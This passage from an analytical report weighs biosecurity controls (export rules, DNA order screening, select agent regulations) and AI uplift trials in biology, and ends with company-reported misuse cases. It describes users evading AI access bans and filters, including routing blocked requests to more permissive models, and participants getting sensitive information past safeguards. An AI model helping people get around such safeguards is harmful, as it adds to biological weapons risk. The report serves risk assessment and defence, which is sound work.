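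These positions are easier to reconcile when we consider who is receiving the help. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) takes three categories from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work. Novices have a general education, sub-experts have advanced scientific knowledge but no practical experience with weapons, and experts have both the knowledge and the experience. How much help people need from AI depends on what they already know.

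Novices lack the most, including the ability to judge the advice they get, and experts need little advice. Advice probably helps most the people in between, who have laboratory skills and can recognize a bad answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in neighboring disciplines may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Seiichi Endo, who ran Aum's work on bacteria, had such a gap because he specialized in viruses.

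If AI helps these people most, limits on information may matter more than the Soviet and Iraqi cases suggest. But very few of them want to hurt anyone. Most are scientists moving into an unfamiliar field to develop a drug or vaccine, and an AI model that refused to help someone like Endo would often refuse to help them too.

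## What material controls stopped and what they cost researchers

If a lack of skill stopped more attackers than a lack of instructions, rules about goods and people should work better than rules about information. Zuckerberg expects governments to find harmful materials easier to control than knowledge, and many biosecurity specialists agree. RAND's August 2026 report lists disrupting access to materials among its nine ways to prevent an AI-assisted attack, according to Axios. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, calls made-to-order DNA an outstanding chokepoint.

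The people who make, sell and ship a chemical or a machine can each check the buyer, whereas anyone can copy a file. Germs are harder to control because they reproduce, and many of the controlled ones also occur in nature. Some poisons are ordinary industrial products. The argument for controlling materials rather than information is therefore most convincing for specialized goods that few companies sell.

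### Export controls and factory inspections

Iraq's gas attack on Halabja in 1988, three years after the Australia Group first met, is weak evidence that the group's controls were useless. The group was small at first, and its early lists covered only chemicals. During the 1980s Iraq could still legally buy germs for its biological program from Western collections. The group added germs and dual-use equipment to its lists in the early 1990s.

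Denying an export license could limit a weapons program even when it did not stop it. In the late 1980s, a European government refused to license large equipment meant for Iraq's main biological weapons plant. Iraq used smaller equipment already in the country, which probably reduced how much the plant could produce but did not keep it from operating.

The evidence on other buyers is just as mixed. The British government told Parliament in 2014 that chemicals exported legally from Britain in the 1980s had probably gone into Syria's weapons program. Britain later restricted exports of those chemicals, but Syria still built up its arsenal. Libya needed foreign companies to build its main chemical weapons plant, and it made mustard gas there only briefly, around 1990. By then governments had tightened the rules on such companies, but the United States had also hinted that it might bomb the plant,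 so Libya had two reasons to stop.

There is no good estimate of how many programs export controls prevented or delayed. Poor Toulabi lists no new chemical program after 1993. Controls may have begun to work once dozens of countries applied them, but the treaty and the end of the Cold War could also explain the lack of new programs. The strongest argument for export controls remains Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's, that they leave a program with mismatched equipment.

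Inspections of the chemical industry have a similar problem. Before 1997, no international inspector had a routine right to visit private chemical plants. The OPCW has since made more than 4,000 industry inspections, about 240 a year before the pandemic. These inspections uncovered none of the major violations known today. Libya's and Syria's hidden stocks became known only after their governments fell. Treaty members can also demand a short-notice inspection of a site they suspect, but none did in the treaty's first 28 years.

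Inspections may still be useful despite that record. A government that wants nerve gas has to keep production out of its commercial plants, which makes the work slower and more expensive, and a company manager who expects inspectors has a reason to refuse an odd request. Inspection reports don't capture these effects, and nobody has measured them.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely buy DNA made to order, and a seller can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous germs and check who the customer is. The industry started doing this on its own. Scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and by the middle of that decade private developers had written screening software for companies' voluntary use, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

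Voluntary screening has the flaw that critics of restrictions describe. A company that screens pays for software and staff, turns away some business and competes with companies that do neither. In June 2026 several leaders of American DNA manufacturers responded by signing an open letter calling for mandatory screening, as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed. The AI companies have an interest here too, since every safeguard on DNA reduces the pressure to restrict their own models. But the manufacturers already screen, and they want a rule that also binds their competitors.

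American law does not yet go that far. A 2024 framework told recipients of federal life-science money to buy only from providers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page of the US health department. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main terms:

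- Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must use screening tools that a federal standards agency has verified, check their customers, and keep records for at least eight years.
- Verified screeners must report flagged orders to federal authorities.
- An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be shut out for up to five years.

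The policy does not bind private buyers or the suppliers that serve only them, so it applies mostly to people who already answer to a federal funder. The next attacker is unlikely to be in that group. The policy still does some good beyond it if certified suppliers find it easier to screen everyone than to run two systems, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to.

AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that would extend mandatory screening to every company selling to American customers, with audits and adversarial testing. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already aiming for the next Congress.

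Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules in its European Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and member governments must approve before it takes effect. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects the American market to spread screening more than diplomacy will, because foreign suppliers that want American customers will have to meet American terms.

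There is no evidence that screening DNA orders has stopped an attacker. It would not have affected Aum, al-Qaeda or the Rajneeshees, who all worked, or tried to work, with germs that other people had collected or grown, and never tried to build one from ordered DNA. The case for screening depends on future attackers trying to do so, which is plausible as the technology spreads. Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 give some idea of how much screening still has to improve. They include screening by more than 80% of suppliers and a 90% success rate in realistic tests, while keeping DNA cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers.

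### Controlled germs after 2001

The American rules on select agents have a longer record. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to the white supremacist Aryan Nations, fraudulently obtained plague bacteria from a commercial supplier. The supplier's staff became suspicious, and police recovered three unopened vials from his car. No law prevented him from having them, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud instead.

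*Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) defends the rules, but Morse co-chaired the government committee that designed the response, which is a reason to read his defense with some care. From 1997, laboratories had to register before they shipped or received a listed germ, but not if they only kept one. As a result, when the FBI investigated the anthrax letters in 2001 and asked which laboratories held the bacterium, the list it got was probably incomplete. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 then barred several categories of people, including those with serious criminal convictions, from having listed germs. A 2002 law required registration for possession and background checks for everyone with access.

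Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010. One of the 3,412 shipments in that period was lost, and the FBI concluded that a shipping facility had destroyed it. The Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the rules, also recorded no thefts in 2024. It inspected laboratories 196 times that year and denied access to 18 people, about one for every 500 who had an active clearance.

These numbers are reassuring but hard to interpret. Nobody kept a comparable count of thefts before the rules, so it is unclear whether thefts fell. A person who fails the check because of an old conviction is not necessarily dangerous, and the check would probably have cleared Bruce Ivins, whom the Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters. START's database lists no biological attack with a living germ since 2011, which could reflect either good control of germs or would-be attackers' lack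 of skill.

The rules also give police grounds to act early, which Japanese detectives lacked with Aum's sarin. Prosecutors could charge Harris only with fraud, but possessing plague bacteria without registration is now a crime.

### What a paper on anthrax cost

In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published the most direct test of whether such rules burden the people who obey them. Writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they compared American research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not on the list. They counted published papers, excluding those the rules could not have affected, such as review articles, and compared them with federal grants recorded in two funding databases. They also traced co-authorship and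 interviewed researchers by phone.

| Subject | On the list | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost of research on *Klebsiella*, an unregulated germ, also rose, by 1.5-fold. If anthrax and Ebola research would have seen the same rise anyway, the extra rise is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. That would mean a given budget bought about 73% fewer anthrax papers and a third fewer Ebola papers than it otherwise would have.

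But the anthrax letters that prompted the laws also prompted a large increase in funding. A field that suddenly gets much more money usually produces less per dollar, because new teams have to learn and grants take years to yield papers. Morse adds that the study did not account for the type of research, the rising price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Universities were also asking scientists to charge more of their salaries to grants, though this should have affected the control too.

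The same regulations covered anthrax and Ebola, yet the cost per paper rose far more for anthrax. One explanation is that Ebola research already took place in the most secure laboratories, so the new rules changed less there. Another is that anthrax attracted much more of the new money, which had nothing to do with the rules. Both probably contributed, so the 3.7-fold figure is best read as an upper limit on the rules' effect on anthrax research.

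By other measures the field grew after 2002, with markedly more papers, new scientists, and more institutions taking part. But more authors also left than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. Some may have been graduate students who finished their degrees and moved on.

The findings on foreign collaboration are often overstated. Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, reports that American laboratories working on anthrax or Ebola were collaborating less with foreign ones. But the underlying study found that joint papers with foreign scientists increased for Ebola and fell only for anthrax research that did not involve live, dangerous bacteria. That is an odd result for a rule about dangerous bacteria. Scientists may have avoided the whole subject, or something else may have caused the drop.

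Some researchers told the team that paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that money for experiments was going to guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, told Grant that getting cleared for a high-security laboratory had taken her about a month in 1998, but took new staff six to nine months by 2010. She had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus that killed an American soldier after he was moved to Germany. Part of this burden came from Army rules that went beyond the law.

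Survey results are similar, though less dramatic. In 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers working with listed germs said they had used research money for required security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules affected their collaborations. In a later survey, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these germs, and respondents rated the background check as the most effective part of the rules. Such a survey would underrepresent people who had quit the field in protest, but the result is still evidence against the idea that compliant scientists see the rules as pointless.

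### Costs nobody has added up

Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reports that the government initially expected the rules to affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. By the end of 2012, just over 400 facilities were registered. The forecast may have been too high, but some institutions may also have given up the work. Critics say that many laboratories destroyed their germ collections instead of registering. The government tried to place unwanted collections elsewhere, and nobody knows how many were lost.

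The number of people with access also fell, from more than 13,000 in 2012 to 8,902 with an active clearance in 2024. The list of germs, the level of funding and the amount of work with live germs may all have changed in that time, so the decline can't simply be attributed to the rules.

The government at first applied the same controls to every listed germ. In response to complaints about breadth, President Obama ordered it in 2010 to single out the most dangerous ones, and officials chose 13 for stricter security. But the list also grew. When the government added the SARS virus, about 38 laboratories faced new requirements, and The Scientist's *Cranking Up Biosecurity* quotes a virologist who warned of a "chilling effect" on the sharing that had marked SARS research. Dias's method could test that prediction.

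More recent evidence comes from a neighboring field. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating American scientists' undisclosed ties to foreign institutions, mostly in China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* compares 35,140 scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018, the first group's output fell relative to the second's. The design is stronger than Dias's because it follows the same people over time and has a much larger comparison group. Although an investigation is more frightening than a registration requirement, the result suggests that security measures can reduce the output of scientists who have done nothing wrong.

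Newer limits have not had time to show measurable effects. In May 2025 the White House banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes germs more harmful. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* reports that both scientists and NIH officials have struggled to apply the criteria consistently. Unclear rules tend to burden researchers who comply, because cautious scientists drop borderline projects that the rules were never meant to stop. A further policy followed in July 2026. The NIH's director, quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), said that it would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for reporting on high-risk work.

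### Who pays outside the rich countries

Both treaties promise their members access to biology and chemistry for peaceful purposes, and many developing countries say the Australia Group breaks that promise. They object that a few mostly rich states, meeting outside the treaties, decide who may buy vaccine equipment or germ samples, and apply those decisions even to countries that comply with the treaties. Iran has been one of the most persistent critics. India objected for years and then joined the group in 2018, which suggests that it minded being excluded at least as much as the controls themselves.

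The group's members reply that they license nearly all legitimate sales. Even if they do, a count of refusals leaves out the orders that laboratories never placed because a seller discouraged them or the paperwork would have taken a year. Nobody has a good estimate of how much research or vaccine production has been prevented this way.

Dual-use controls can do damage when governments apply them very broadly. In 2001 the United States held up childhood vaccines for Iraq under UN sanctions because it feared military use, then released them after protests. Those sanctions were much harsher than the Australia Group's licensing, so the episode is better evidence of how bad such controls can get than of how they normally work.

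### Setting the two sides against each other

A restriction helps if the harm it prevents, *b*(1 − *e*)*A*, is greater than the protection it removes, *dD*. For the select agent rules, Dias's study gives a rough ceiling on part of *d*. Suppose research on the listed germs provides a tenth of defenders' protection from germs like these, and the rest comes from hospitals, existing drugs and general research. Losing a third of that research would put *d* at about 0.03, and losing 73% would put it at about 0.07. With the earlier illustrative values of 100 for *A* and 200 for *D*, defenders would lose 7 to 15 units of protection. If half of attackers got around the rules, access to the listed germs would have to be the binding barrier for at least 14% to 29% of the expected harm for the rules to help.

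Lack of skill stopped most would-be attackers before access to germs became their main problem. But the harm the controls did to research is probably overstated, because the papers a field loses first are often its least valuable, and because the highest estimate attributes every change after 2001 to the rules. In the best-known delay in Ebola research, a vaccine that protected monkeys in 2005 sat unused for years, mainly because no company saw a market for it.

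The harm from slowing research may also be understated. Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, two infectious disease researchers, pointed out that slower research leaves people more exposed to natural epidemics as well as attacks. Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2013 and 2016, while no attacker is known to have killed anyone with it. For a germ like Ebola, *D* could be far larger than *A*.

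DNA screening probably does more good for the burden it imposes. Sellers do most of the work, most orders raise no alarm, and customers who pass screening still get their DNA. New companies, and buyers in countries that sellers know little about, may have more trouble proving who they are. The benefit depends on how many future attackers will need to order DNA and how many of them screening catches. After October 2027, federal testing under the new American policy should give a first estimate of how many it catches. How many attackers will need to order DNA will remain a matter of judgment, as the equivalent question is for almost every control on materials.

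## What trials of AI help in biology found

Researchers use uplift trials to measure how much better people do at biology tasks with AI models than with ordinary resources such as web search. This difference is called uplift. The researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the internet, and the other can use the internet and AI models. Graders then score the results, ideally without knowing which group each volunteer was in. The researchers often use models without their usual safeguards, to learn what a model could contribute to an attack if the safeguards failed.

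The trials always use a substitute task in place of making a biological weapon. In some, participants do harmless laboratory work, which is slow and expensive to test. In others, they write a plan, which is much cheaper to test but can't show whether they could carry it out.

Trials became more important once models started beating experts on written tests. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 did better in early 2025 than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Few companies had tested how much this helped people using the models. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic, with a trial, though OpenAI had published a trial of its GPT-4 model in early 2024. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to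 write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked four hours a day for eight weeks on five tasks. Three of the tasks were the core steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy.

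The organizers gave the volunteers goals but no instructions and left them to work out which supplies they needed. They randomly chose 77 volunteers to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

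The result is uncertain because few people finished. If three more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group's completion rate would have been 38% higher than the other group's instead of 21% lower. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each, so it is small even when each task is manageable, and one or two lucky participants can substantially change the comparison.

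Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one.

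The individual tasks give more information because more people completed them. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five. In growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

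A real attacker might do better or worse than these volunteers. The organizers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and the volunteers didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks. About 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, although the models could interpret images. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, says it is still unknown whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real effect.

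A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a similar outcome. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to make a harmless peptide, a short chain of the building blocks of proteins. Those with an AI model did somewhat better than those with only the internet, but ten people are far too few to rule out chance. Wrong answers from the model also slowed some participants down.

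### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Some readers took the Active Site trial as proof that a lack of tacit knowledge is what stops novices. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a study by researchers from the nonprofit SecureBio and from RAND, checked this using the volunteers' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. It looked at one core task in which the volunteers first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

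The notebooks weaken the tacit knowledge explanation. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 27 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four chose the right materials but the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The original records had seemed to support the explanation because 56 of the 60 had asked for the right materials and only 12 of them succeeded, but many of the 56 had also asked for the wrong ones.

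Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate of hands-on success, because the people who chose badly might also have been worse at lab work. Even so, at least part of the failure came from bad advice. The researchers also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that 2025 models made, and handle poorly worded questions much better. The trial therefore probably understates how much current models would help. But more than half of the people with a workable plan still failed, so better advice would not have been enough for everyone.

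The volunteers' opinions also suggest that text was a poor substitute for demonstration. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, volunteers with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Four times as accurate on a computer

Novices gained far more from models of the same generation on tasks that required no lab work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult questions and computer tasks related to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They wanted to improve on Anthropic's earlier trials, which had found that AI notably helped with planning and had contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Novices with AI were 4.16 times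 as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also answered four of the question sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three.

The figure of 4.16 sounds more alarming than the underlying scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the novices with AI were still wrong most of the time. The comparison with experts is also less impressive than it looks, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had ample time. A few novices also found some of the questions posted online in full, so the researchers cut one set of questions short.

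Still, an effect this large is unlikely to be an accident. The novices also weren't getting everything they could from the models, which often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them. Almost nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The gap between 4.16 on a computer and 1.42 in a laboratory is only a rough indication of how much is lost between getting an answer and carrying it out, because the tasks, volunteers and scoring differed.

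### Trained scientists

OpenAI's 2024 trial included 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, who answered questions about making a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the PhDs and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant. If the difference between the groups was real, GPT-4 helped the more expert group more.

More recent trials of this kind appear mainly in system cards, the documents that AI companies publish about testing new models. In April 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, without its safeguards, with biologists who had PhDs but no weapons expertise. They had 16 working hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus whose method is already public. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

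| Help available | Tested | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working without a person | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The people using Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt contained two critical errors. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical errors notable.

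The differences between models are harder to interpret. People using Opus 4.6 made an average of one more error than people using the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had three days instead of four. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.5 by 1.3 errors, which is only a slightly larger gap. Mythos Preview also did about as well alone as with a trained biologist, which fits Zhang's finding that people often add little to what a model can do on paper.

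In a second trial, ten biologists with PhDs used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. The graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noted that the model had sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. These specialists could usually devise largely feasible scenarios without AI help.

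The strongest sign of change came in June 2026, when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on a defensive problem. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to design protection for a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant diseases. Two of the three teams without a specialist scored higher than every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

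Anthropic read this as a sign that the model had erased the specialists' advantage. The result fits that reading, since non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five if the two kinds of team were equally good. But six teams are too few to show how large any remaining gap is. The 72.5 days is the graders' judgment, and no team tried the task without AI.

Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams. This time the specialists did slightly better because they noticed technical details that the model had missed, though graders could not reliably tell which teams were which. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

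Harmful plans did not reach the same standard. In June, five teams that each included a biologist with a PhD used Mythos 5 to plan a biological attack, and scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan. In September, some of Anthropic's science fellows, who were not weapons specialists, tried to design a dangerous agent with Mythos 5.1. Reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought that models help most where people know least. One of them cautioned that people may not notice a model's mistakes outside their own field. The June tests support this caution, since Mythos 5 did better on chemistry for users who knew more chemistry. In September Anthropic reported that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward.

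Anthropic uses these results to decide whether a model crosses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 crossed this threshold, but applied the corresponding safeguards. A model crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts who could develop a new weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models."

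MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic's conclusion on the higher threshold depends mostly on exercises with people. These are the right tests to use, but groups of five to twelve are too small to detect moderate changes between models. Anthropic also designs the tests of its own product, although outside experts grade many of them.

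All these tests with trained scientists ended with a written plan, so the best evidence about how AI affects professionals' laboratory work comes from ordinary research. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

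### Are novices the wrong people to test?

Critics of the Active Site trial argue that companies would add safeguards too late if they waited for a trial to show that novices can produce a virus with AI. Trained people know what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, so they will benefit from a better model before novices do. By the time a trial shows that novices can succeed, people with some training may have had dangerous help for years. The critics add that Aum Shinrikyo's scientists and the suspect in the anthrax letters were not novices.

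The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with PhDs. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to be equally dangerous.

About 6% of the novices completed the trial's core tasks, so experts could be at most about 17 times as likely to complete them, far below the factor of 1,500. But those novices had a free laboratory and did not have to make a weapon. For a complete attack, a novice's chance of success could easily be thousands of times smaller than an expert's. The calculation also assumes that experts are as likely as anyone else to want to commit mass murder, which nobody has measured.

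Both sides have reason to care about people with a bachelor's degree in biology or chemistry, who are much more numerous than PhDs and much more capable than novices. None of these trials tested people with real laboratory experience at the bench. The trial author writing for METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but warns that these will be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and experts differ so much that small groups are hard to balance. One solution to the balancing problem is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten of their novices.

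Money is a smaller obstacle to running these trials than it seems. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark. But it needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

### What forecasters expected

Before the Active Site results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

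| Median forecast of success on all core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists were the least accurate, even in predicting how novices would do without AI. Some of them may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

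The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is a reasonable response, because the results were surprising but the trial was small and tested only one way AI could contribute to an outbreak.

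The forecasters expected slow progress if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These numbers look low now that Rodriguez and colleagues have found that newer models avoid several of the errors that held people back. Parry and colleagues also note that AI has been outpacing most near-term forecasts on written tests.

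### How often would AI help make the difference?

Uplift trials come closest to measuring *b*, the share of harm for which the restricted capability is the binding barrier. If uplift is *U* and AI doesn't change how many people try, then 1 − 1/*U* of the successes would not have happened without AI. An uplift of 2 means half of the successes depended on AI, and an uplift of 1 means none did.

| Evidence on novices with mid-2025 models | Uplift (95% interval) | Implied *b* |
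|---|---|---|
| All core laboratory tasks, direct count | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0 (0–0.62) |
| All core laboratory tasks, pooled model | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) | 0.24 (0–0.57) |
| Typical laboratory task, pooled model | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | 0.30 (0–0.62) |
| Questions and tasks on a computer | 4.16 (2.63–6.87) | 0.76 (0.62–0.85) |

The laboratory rows are better evidence about attacks because an attacker has to make something. They suggest that, for novices with mid-2025 models, *b* was probably between 0 and 0.6, and most likely below 0.3.

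The true value for 2026 models is probably higher, because they give fewer wrong answers. It could also be higher if AI persuades more people to try, which no trial measures. It could be lower if most attackers would fail at a later stage where AI doesn't help, such as turning an agent into a weapon.

The value of *b* also varies between attackers. Lack of AI help is rarely what stops specialists, who can make a plan without it, or complete beginners, most of whom failed with or without it. The June and September exercises suggest that *b* is highest for trained scientists working outside their specialty, but the exercises tested only planning, so they can't show how many of these scientists would succeed in a laboratory.

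The forecasters' answers allow a rough check of the formula. When they imagined a repeat trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate of the risk of a very large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A little over half of the risk would come from the additional uplift, whereas the formula gives 80% for an uplift of 5. Some of the difference makes sense, because accidents and skilled attackers don't depend on what novices can do.

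With the earlier illustrative values of 100 for *A* and 200 for *D*, and half of attackers getting around the rule, a *b* of 0.3 would justify a restriction that reduces defenders' protection by up to 7.5%. A *b* of 0.6 would justify a reduction of up to 15%. A model that refuses only requests about weapons probably stays under both limits. One that refuses most questions about viruses would exceed both, assuming this reduces protection by 20%.

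## What AI controls have done in practice

Uplift trials estimate what a model could add to an attack if its safeguards failed. They don't measure how well the safeguards hold up against real users, and most of the evidence on that comes from the companies that run the safeguards. There is more public evidence about other controls. Anyone can test an open-weight model, lawyers wrote at length about a government order that switched off two models in June 2026, and satellites can photograph data centers.

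### Five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the fullest account of refusals and monitoring. It covers activity the company had disrupted since December 2025, including five cases of biological research that could have served a weapons program as well as medicine. Anthropic believes that no company had published such evidence before. The people involved were working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, so they had already evaded one restriction by using Claude.

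The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application suggested that civilians would do the work, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists, banned the accounts behind it, and warned other AI companies and the authorities. The operator returned within days and sent sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models. The research seems to have continued.

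The filters did better in the second case. A researcher got around the ban on users in that country and sent thousands of messages over several weeks to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. But the filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which gave mostly clerical help.

In the other three cases, the filters mostly did not intervene. In about an hour, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The other two projects redesigned toxins, largely with the stated aim of developing drugs. Anthropic had built the filters to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were experts whose work might lead to medicines.

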